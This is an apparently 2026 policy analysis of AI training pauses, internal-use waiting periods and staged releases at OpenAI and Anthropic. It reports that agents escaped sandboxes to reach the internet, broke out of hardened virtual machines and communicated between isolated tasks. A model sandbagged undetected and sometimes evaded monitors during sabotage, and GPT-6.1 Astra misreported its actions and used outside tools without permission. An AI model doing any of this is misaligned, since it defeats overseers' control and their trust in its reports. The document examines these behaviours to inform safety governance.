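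OpenAI has since proposed shared limits that would also depend on developers showing adequate safeguards. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would judge when a model has reached a threshold by combining several tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is useful because a developer can track it throughout pretraining, before the model can do anything dangerous. But the proposal does not specify what a developer must do to pass, so the reviewers would face the same problem Westover describes.

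### Which runs stop

OpenAI's summer pause consisted of several pauses with different scopes. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused RL for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". It also kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold beyond those two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

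As OpenAI described it, the two-week pause covered only models "intended for deployment". It did not cover internal research models like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had separately stopped work with that one. The agent that escaped in September also ran on an internal research model. Nobody can say whether a wider pause in the summer would have prevented the escape, since the two weeks had ended long before. Even so, a company that pauses only the models it plans to deploy is likely to leave out some of its riskiest ones.

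The September pause was broader, covering training, testing and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, with "tool use" defined broadly. The wider scope makes sense because an agent can get through a gap in the network as easily during a test as during training. The restart came on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. The full pause was probably shorter, since OpenAI stopped the affected run first and announced the wider halt only on 25 September, six days before the restart.

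Anthropic's delay had the narrowest scope, a single pretraining run. It was also the easiest to carry out because the run had not started.

Switching off a run can be harder than it sounds. TechSpot reports in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. A decision to pause is of little use if the company has never checked that it can stop its agents quickly, so it should test this in drills beforehand.

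OpenAI also has a rule for stopping individual runs. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour could pass between detection and the pause, which is a long time when hundreds of fast agents are running, but much less than the days that the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

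The rule's best feature is that when people are unsure, they need proof that nothing is wrong before continuing. It would have required such proof from the staff who let the suspicious test continue in June.

### What may continue

Forlini reports that during the summer pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on its customer products. OpenAI meant the smaller runs to show how the models behave, whether the safeguards work, and whether the largest run could safely go ahead. Exempting these runs from the pause is reasonable, because a company can hardly learn how its safeguards perform in RL without doing any RL.

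The exception for smaller runs is also the easiest to abuse. Ten runs of a tenth of the size use as much computing as the one large run they replace. They won't produce the same model, but they can produce many of the discoveries that go into the next one, since half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted within a small computing limit. A company that pauses training should therefore limit the total computing for exempt runs as well as the size of each, and write down in advance what question each run is meant to answer. OpenAI's August account does not give the size or number of its smaller runs, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the paused work moved to them.

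OpenAI did put the exempt work in a sensible order. It required the strictest security for all work with Astra, and much of this work had to wait until staff moved it to better protected environments. They moved safety and alignment work first, which gave safety researchers a head start, much as a waiting period would.

Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research either. In a footnote quoted by Rojas, Amodei writes that he expects this research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month when the next model's pretraining should have begun.

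The transfer of staff reduces capability research more directly. More than 100 people are moving from the RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of their colleagues had already moved in recent months for an indefinite period. If the newer group goes back as soon as pretraining starts, the delay will have added only about six weeks of their work in these areas.

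### What staff must fix

OpenAI used the summer pause to work on monitoring, alignment and security. Before then, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier RL runs and internal use of frontier models, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The new monitoring system covers all RL and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

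The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token (a word or part of a word). If a detector finds something suspicious, larger automated investigators examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing, so a company with a fixed number of chips for the monitored work could do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of it. Good monitoring therefore slows research a little even after the pause ends.

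The security work was harder. OpenAI redesigned its research environments so that a single break-in should not give an agent access to the internet. But it left some connections open because its systems needed them to collect measurements, keep logs and check identities. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg's, OpenAI later set AI agents to attack these connections, and they found flaws in nearly all the services involved. Each flaw gave the agents some limited route to the internet.

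OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are programs that imitate separate computers, and agents that communicated between tasks that should have been isolated.

One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the error since February. At the time, nobody knew that the error was a security risk, and no new version had been released, so users kept running the old one. OpenAI would have been exposed to this flaw even if all its own software had been perfect. The pause also made other people's software safer.

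These findings cast doubt on the summer's repairs. OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments then, and either missed these flaws or considered them tolerable. In the second pause, it attacked them with far more computing power and its strongest models. This is a better test because the next model to test the restrictions will be about as strong. OpenAI also gave up filtering the internet connection and trained without one.

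Anthropic has no public list of repairs for its delay, only the general aims of better security and alignment. Security has a fairly natural test, because the company can hire people to try to steal the weights. It is much harder to say how aligned the current models must be before it is safe to train a stronger one.

### Who approves the restart

The people who can best judge whether a problem has been fixed often work on the team that wants to resume training. A company therefore needs to name someone outside that team to approve the restart, and to specify in advance what evidence that person must see. Such a rule would fit naturally in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and on responding to critical safety incidents.

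The table shows what the companies disclosed about each restart, according to *Pacing model development*, IANS, Reuters and Ortutay.

| Pause | Condition for restarting | Outcome by early December | Missing from these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | No test stated; OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend monitoring | RL resumed | Exact dates; results of the attacks |
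| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | More evidence from smaller runs that models are aligned and safeguards work | No restart reported | How much evidence is enough |
| OpenAI's September pause | Proof that the gap is closed, and further attacks by its own testers | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access | Who approved the restart |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | January at the earliest | What counts as enough progress; who decides |

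The September pause had the clearest conditions for resuming. In its incident report, OpenAI named two tasks, each with a recognisable end. In its statement to the press, it promised more loosely to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition depends on the company's own judgment, so the incident report's wording is a better model for anyone planning a pause.

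Even the better wording did not say how hard testers had to look for flaws or how few they had to find before training could restart. If they find ten flaws in a week, the company can conclude that the testing works or that there are probably more flaws. One possible rule is to restart only after testers have done a fixed amount of testing since the last repair and found nothing serious.

OpenAI also restarted training while it was still changing its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted to require before any frontier RL run continued, and it resumed such runs three days later. It may have prepared good documentation for them, but Reuters' account of the restart mentions only the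 tests and the repairs.

Outsiders can find problems that the company's own testers miss. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired everything affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this. A company that wants to be believed could ask such reviewers to check the repairs before it restarts, though this may take a few more days.

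It is not clear whether OpenAI has resumed its largest training run, which had been on hold since August. The company said in October that it was training its most advanced models again, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that this covered RL and internal use. Neither KSL nor Reuters mentions the largest run, which OpenAI may have started, changed, split up or dropped. OpenAI's silence about it makes the summer pause hard to assess, because this run was the largest single thing the company said it had stopped.

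### If the fix fails

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security upgrades after the attack on Hugging Face were insufficient. An agent reached the internet again about a month after OpenAI publicly described those upgrades.

OpenAI responded with a wider pause and then a stricter rule. Training will stay offline until the company judges that its safeguards can adequately reduce the risk of unauthorised actions on the internet. This is a good way to respond to a second failure. If a safeguard has failed, every run that relies on it is in doubt, so the company should stop them all, not just the one in which it noticed the problem. It should also no longer assume that a slightly better version of the same safeguard will work.

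OpenAI told the press that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. That is honest, but the company has not explained what it would do if agents escaped from the offline environment too. A plan could, for instance, require an outside reviewer's agreement to resume training after a second failure of the same kind, and require the company to abandon the run after a third.

Anthropic plans to extend the delay if Amodei and his colleagues are not satisfied by January. It was wise to make the date conditional, but there will be pressure to keep to it once the chips are reserved, the staff are ready and investors have read about January in the news. Anyone arguing for a longer delay will need to know what evidence would be enough to justify one, and Anthropic has not said.

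Pressure to make up for lost time continues after the restart. To recover six weeks over the next 12, a company has to do 18 weeks' work in that time, 50% faster than before. The easiest steps to shorten are the ones that produce no visible progress, such as checking a new environment or investigating an odd alert. If the company also starts all its delayed runs on the same day, its monitoring staff will get the most alerts when they know the new system least well.

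OpenAI avoided some of this in the summer by reviewing each piece of work separately before letting it resume. A company can stage the whole restart in a similar way, beginning with safety work and small runs, waiting until the monitoring has worked on those for a while, and starting the largest run last. It should also push back its later deadlines by the length of the pause, so that nobody has to make up the lost time.

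## Limiting a company's own use of an unreleased model

During a release pause, a company's researchers can still use the withheld model to build its successor. If the successor is better at research, it speeds up work on the next model. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A training pause only partly slows it, because research with existing models continues. To slow it directly, the company has to set separate limits on what its own staff and agents may do with a new model.

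### How much companies rely on their own models

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other end is "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow this.

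Anthropic uses its models for much more than mundane tasks. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code in June, although a company can write far more code without learning much more. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is better evidence because it concerns how quickly the models are improving, but Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

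A few weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company explained in an amended securities filing that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Constantin adds that, the day before the essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

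Researchers inside a company also have better models than everyone else. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* uses a chart from METR to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on AECI, the chart's index of capability, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public.

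The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Most employees had access to an early Mythos model in late February, more than three months before the public got a model of that class. If the team that built a model used it earlier, the gap between internal use and public release was longer than the chart shows.

### Waiting periods and freezes

A company or government can impose a waiting period, which ends after a fixed time, or a freeze, which bars the use of any model above a set capability level for capability research, no matter how old the model is. elifland and romeo also distinguish rules that apply only inside the company from "uniform" rules, which make customers wait too.

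A waiting period can be based on a model's age or its capability. Under a nine-month age rule, researchers may use only models that are at least nine months old. Under a capability rule, they may also use a newer model if it is no more capable than the models the company had nine months ago. The capability rule is harder to administer because someone has to measure capability, but it lets a company replace a badly behaved model with a safer one that is equally capable.

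A freeze becomes stricter over time. Westover's suggested ban on using models made after January 2026 is much like a freeze. In December 2026, it would keep researchers about 11 months behind, and the lag would grow by a month every month. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent capability limit is feasible within one country only if the limit is fairly high.

These rules have different effects on the gap between private and public models.

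| Rule | What the company may use for capability research | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause alone | The newest model, immediately | Widens it |
| Waiting period inside the company | Models that have completed the wait | Can put customers ahead of researchers, if the company releases the model during the wait |
| Waiting period for customers too | Models that have completed the wait | Customers and researchers can start on the same day, but both are behind what the company has trained |
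| Freeze inside the company | Models up to the set level | Customers can get further ahead with each release |
| Freeze for customers too | Models up to the set level | Nobody uses stronger models, but the company may still train and store them |

None of these rules requires a company to release anything. If a 90-day waiting period had begun when most Anthropic employees got the early Mythos model, it would have ended in late May. The public had to wait until 9 June, so the company's researchers would still have had access first.

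### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. It would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During the wait, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

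Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days per model, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short one keeps the company from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation.

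Häggström, who wants AI development to stop altogether, considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that Claude would need six more generations to reach the capabilities he fears. Six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with older models. Lifland sees some value in the practice it would give Anthropic's staff, who will have to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, as they would under a 90-day rule. But if researchers usually wait two weeks for a new model anyway, the 14-day wait will change very little.

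Anthropic promises not to use any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The wording doesn't specify whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. If it is the industry's, a model that is Anthropic's best but weaker than a rival's would be exempt. The wording also doesn't specify how large an advance must be to count, or who decides.

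It is also unclear when the 14 days begin. They run from the end of training, but a company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Taken literally, the promise would allow researchers to use a checkpoint for capability research until training ends, though Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this.

The permitted uses are broad and include safety research, security work and building products. Some uses are hard to classify as permitted or prohibited. A coding agent that repairs experiment-scheduling software isn't doing research, but it speeds up everyone who is. Amodei calls data-filtering code mundane, whereas Larsen and Dean count data filtering as capability work when they classify how a company uses its computing power.

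Anthropic's earlier limit on its use of one frontier model depended on the state of the safeguards rather than a fixed number of days. A company can use both kinds of limit, with the fixed period as a minimum.

annawang proposes a stricter and more precise rule. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and the waiting period would start then. Until it ended, staff could continue training the checkpoint but otherwise use it only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint against a specific incident, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage.

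Because annawang's rule bans nearly all internal use, it avoids most arguments about what counts as capability research. But it also keeps the model from employees who would have used it for other work, such as accounting or finding security flaws.

### Public release as a condition for research

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's proposal but would add a condition that the public have access to a model for at least 90 days before the company uses it to build a successor. In his example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for internal AI research unless Fable, the version with more safeguards, had been available to the public.

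Without limits on internal use, Patel expects the gap between private and public models to grow. Before a release, a company has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, prepare its cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for things its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. As progress speeds up, the company loses more of its lead by doing this work, while current sales matter less than reaching superintelligence first. Even if the gap stays the same in months, the difference in capability grows.

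Patel also argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is too dangerous to use for building the next model. If a company's monitoring can't catch a user making a biological weapon, he writes, nobody should trust it to catch agents that poison training data or leave backdoors for their successors. He thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before recursive self-improvement.

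Patel's argument is only partly convincing. A misuse filter protects against malicious customers, and a company may reasonably trust its own researchers more than it trusts millions of strangers. If misuse is the only unsolved problem, the model could be safe to use internally even though it would be dangerous to release. But if the worry is that the model itself misbehaves, or that monitoring would miss the misbehavior, Patel is right that keeping the model inside the company doesn't help, because its work there affects every later model.

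Under his rule, a release pause would also limit internal use. Anthropic, for example, is withholding models until its misuse filters improve. It could not use those models to develop their successors until 90 days after their release, which would give outsiders time to look for faults. A company impatient to start the 90 days might release a model before its safeguards were ready, so the rule would need separate safety requirements for release.

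Brinton suggests a simpler version with no fixed wait, in which companies may use only publicly released models for internal research. He admits this would not slow AI enough by itself. The advantage is that companies keep their revenue and the public can see roughly what their researchers are using.

### Blocking use or limiting computing

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal use of models than make companies move computing away from capability research. According to elifland and romeo, who wrote their comparison partly in response to him, he discusses this mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. Amodei's proposed law has similar elements. It would require companies to assess the risks before each internal deployment of a new frontier model, and it would let the government block the deployment.

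One of the best arguments for blocking internal use of a model comes from the AI Futures Project, which generally favors limits on computing. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing research would probably help, but above all the company should stop using that model until it has good protections. A cap on computing would let the model keep running on fewer chips, and a few copies may be enough for sabotage.

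A waiting period also helps before anyone has caught the model misbehaving. It delays when the AIs doing research become capable enough to sabotage that research or shape their successors' goals. The older models used in the meantime might be misaligned too, but people have had longer to study them, and they are less capable of hiding misalignment.

elifland and romeo still rate caps at least as highly, and one advantage they see is that the slowdown is immediate. A company that loses most of its research chips runs fewer experiments the next morning. A company that has to use slightly older models may hardly notice at first.

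Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break a waiting period by using the model on chips that nobody monitors. An inspector therefore needs a verified account of the company's computing, as well as a check on which model the researchers are using.

elifland and romeo hold their view loosely. They think it very possible that they will change their minds, and would back whichever policy turned out to be much more feasible. For now that may be the waiting period, because Anthropic is already trying a short one and its chief executive wants a longer one in law.

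### Three models with and without a 60-day wait

A 60-day wait delays the next model by much less than 60 days. Suppose, for example, that a company has just finished Model 1. Researchers would need 180 days to develop each successor with only the previous model, Model 0. They work 1.5 times as fast with Model 1 and twice as fast with Model 2, and they start on each successor as soon as the last one is finished.

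Without a waiting period, the company finishes Model 2 after 180/1.5 = 120 days, and Model 3 after another 180/2 = 90 days.

With the waiting period, researchers use Model 0 for the first 60 days and complete 60 days' worth of work. The remaining 120 days' worth takes 80 days with Model 1, so Model 2 is ready on day 140. They keep using Model 1 for the next 60 days and complete 90 days' worth of work. The last 90 days' worth takes 45 days with Model 2, so Model 3 is ready on day 245.

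| | Finished, no wait | In research use, no wait | Finished, 60-day wait | In research use, 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 60 |
| **Model 2** | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 140 | Day 200 |
| **Model 3** | Day 210 | Day 210 | Day 245 | Day 305 |

Two waits totalling 120 days make Model 3 only 35 days late, although researchers start using it 95 days late. A 14-day wait would make it about 8 days late. In general, each wait delays the next model by

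waiting period × (1 − speed with the older model / speed with the newer model).

If the newer model doesn't speed up research, waiting to use it doesn't delay research. If it doubles the speed, a 60-day wait sets research back 30 days. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the policy's advantages, because the rule delays research more when takeoff is fast and therefore more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

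A waiting period slows research more when new models appear more often. If a company finished one every 30 days, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers two models behind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates a whole takeoff and finds that the wait delays superintelligence by about four months. Gould and Bostock attribute the short delay to research continuing with a model only slightly behind the newest.

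The example assumes that a better model speeds up every part of development. But a large training run can take weeks regardless of the researchers' skill, so the actual delay could be shorter.

In this example, if the company sells each model as soon as it is finished, customers get Model 2 on day 140, two months before the company may use it for capability research. If the company also pauses release for 90 days, customers get Model 2 on day 230, a month after the company's researchers do.

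### Ways around the rule

A company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into many small ones. Suppose the rule applies to any model at least 10% better than the one before it, on some agreed measure. Five upgrades of 5% each would improve the model by about 28% without triggering a wait. annawang would prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The second upgrade would then trigger the rule, because the two together add just over 10%. She would also penalise a developer who wrongly claimed that a model was exempt.

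A company could also get around the rule by having the new model produce training data. The model could write solutions to thousands of hard problems, and the company could train the successor on them. The company might argue that the model hadn't done research, because it hadn't designed an experiment or made any research decision. Larsen and Dean rightly include data generation in capability work, and a waiting period should cover it explicitly.

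Safety work is harder to deal with because it often overlaps with capabilities work. If researchers use the new model to find and fix RL tasks on which agents can cheat, the next model will probably be more honest. It will probably also be more capable, because it gets its rewards for solving the tasks instead of cheating. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. Anthropic's phrase "aimed at improving the capabilities" refers to the researchers' purpose, which a team can easily describe favourably and outsiders would struggle to check.

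The Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them or the rules became too complicated. Safety researchers would then lose the head start that is one of the main benefits of a waiting period. As a compromise, the Project suggests limiting safety research to a set share of computing and requiring the company to publish the results. Larsen and Dean use a stricter rule when measuring computing, counting any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

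Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic, so a rival with an account could use a new Claude model for capability research on the day of its release, while Anthropic's researchers waited. Amodei's proposed law would restrict what anyone may do with the model, but it would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do frontier AI research during the wait, much as Fable 5 already limits such help. That would stop the simplest requests, but a determined rival could still break its research into programming tasks that look like any other customer's.

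The developer could exploit the same gap by paying an outside firm to generate data with the public model and send it back. The AI Futures Project's proposed limits on computing would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and a waiting period would need the same ban. Making customers wait as well would close both routes, but defenders and outside safety researchers would lose access along with the rivals.

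## How to run a staged release pause

In a staged release, a company gives a finished model to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to continue, wait or withdraw the model. The pause is the time between steps. Each group should be small enough to limit the harm from a mistake, and different enough from the previous group to reveal something new.

### From company testers to open weights

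The company's own testers go first, to find out what the model can do and whether it respects limits, such as an instruction to leave a password file alone. Nobody yet knows how the model behaves, so they should work in sealed environments and monitor every agent. OpenAI also required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Before moving to the next stage, a company needs test results for every dangerous ability in its safety framework, and safeguards that its own testers have tried hard to break. Going back is easiest at this stage, because the company can retrain or drop the model without taking anything away from customers.

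Outside evaluators and government testers, who gain nothing from the launch, check whether they reach the same conclusions as the company. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the law to require outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Evaluators often need an unfiltered version of the model to measure its full capabilities, so their systems need as much protection as the company's. OpenAI promised in August to recommend security controls to its testing partners. The company should move to the next stage only after it has fixed the problems the evaluators found and they have tested the fixes. It can reverse this stage by closing the few accounts it opened for testing.

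The next group consists of vetted users who need a dangerous ability for their work, such as people who defend computer networks. The company learns whether the model helps them and whether it can tell their work from an attack. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, sorts these users into tiers by identity, purpose, security and the number of people their work protects. The more a tier can do with the model, the stricter the vetting and monitoring. The best evidence for moving to the next stage is that defenders have repaired the flaws they found. If they find hundreds and repair ten, the company should wait. The company can end a user's access at any time, but it cannot retrieve an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) that the user has saved.

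Next, the company releases the model to a limited set of ordinary customers. They should get exactly the filters that everyone will get later, so that the company tests the product it will actually sell. The company learns how often something serious goes wrong, how often the filters block legitimate work, and whether its staff can keep up with the alerts. It should keep the previous model running so that it can switch these customers back within minutes.

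At general release, the company has to find and stop misuse faster than it spreads. OpenAI's April plan lists ways to tighten control after a launch: blocking more kinds of request, lowering quotas, making users prove their identity again, moving them to a lower tier or cutting them off. A company can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5, but this hurts customers who have built products on it.

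Some companies go on to publish the weights, and they cannot take them back afterward. Before publishing, they need to know whether the model would be acceptable without safeguards, because someone will remove them. Experts should therefore remove the safeguards and test how much harm the model could do. A good record after general release is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, since the filters may explain that record.

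### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known early case. The company announced the model on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It first published the smallest of four versions, which has 124 million weights, and withheld the larger ones from the public. The two middle versions followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November.

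In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research groups. Cornell researchers found that readers gave text by the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which is too low to rely on alone. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own replication of the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in August.

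OpenAI staged this release by model size rather than by user group. It published the weights each time, so it could not have reversed any stage. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was useful, because GPT-2 may have been fairly harmless anyway. But OpenAI got nearly nine months of research into persuasion and detection at little cost, since no paying customers were waiting for the model.

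### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it generally. It gave the model to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The public first got access to a model of this class nine weeks later, with Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

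Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that the risks now justified binding regulation rather than transparency alone. But a few dozen defenders looking for flaws could not show how the model's successors would behave in other work, and Mythos 5's misbehaviour later surprised Anthropic.

OpenAI criticised this kind of restriction in its April plan, without naming Anthropic. It argued that limiting such models to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers will not wait. Yet OpenAI also restricted its own hacking model, so the companies disagreed mainly about how many users should have access. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April for vetted security professionals and expected their number to grow from several hundred to several thousand, according to Parameter (2026).

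OpenAI's larger group has an advantage when many organisations run the same flawed software. If a bank finds a flaw and fixes it only in its own systems, a hospital running the same software is still exposed. But each extra account is another that an attacker could steal.

For 13 days, from 26 June until general release on 9 July, OpenAI withheld the whole GPT-5.6 model from everyone except a small group that the US government had vetted. OpenAI had improved the safeguards by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity and by using automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards for many different requests. The evidence about the safeguards came from these attacks rather than from watching the first customers.

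### Astra's delay and launch

OpenAI's delay of Astra in August and September 2026 combined a training pause with a release pause. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI added that it had restarted the paused large RL run on 28 August. The October reports left unclear what had happened to that run, but it had apparently resumed before Astra's launch.

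The test results strongly support the rating. OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them in training. Astra scored 39% on turning them into attacks, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

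OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers and developers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Microsoft opened its own limited programme the same day. By 8 September, Astra was on general sale through Amazon's cloud (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The delay before launch lasted 27 days, and the limited stage lasted about five.

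After that, OpenAI still withheld the most dangerous ability. The version on general sale can review code and repair flaws, but it refuses to write a working exploit, even as a demonstration. A small group of testers was the first to use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Companies with an enterprise plan had to switch Astra on before their staff could use it. This seems better than withholding the entire model, because people who don't need exploits, such as lawyers and accountants, don't have to wait.

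The company also started with strict filters, which it planned to loosen later, and warned that they would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Starting strict is sensible because a wrongly blocked customer can try again.

The evidence that Astra would behave well on its own was mixed. OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead. It first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, then gave the figure as 48% two days later. Astra did not do so in any test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

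But Astra often recognised that it was in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, according to the AI publication Transformer. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

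OpenAI responded by monitoring all customer work in which Astra uses tools and stopping anything that looks unauthorised. This is useful, but OpenAI's move to general release relied partly on a monitor that its own tests had shown the model could sometimes evade.

The evidence kept changing after launch. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health test in the system card and added results from updated alignment tests. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Customers had already been using the model for weeks, but an always-on agent can do things that a chatbot cannot. A new product of this kind should have its own staged release even if it runs on the same weights.

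### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is better described as a cancellation than a delay, because OpenAI was not planning to repair this version and launch it later. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI was cancelling a launch planned for October and would work on the safety of future models instead. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), however, called the decision a delay.

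OpenAI withheld the whole model from all customers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. But it wrote better and could complete harder tasks without help.

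OpenAI had called the previous version its most aligned model less than four weeks earlier. A company therefore cannot assume that a small update is as safe as the model it replaces, so each version has to pass the first step again. The first step worked in this case because testers inside the company found the problem and OpenAI did not overrule them to keep the planned launch date.

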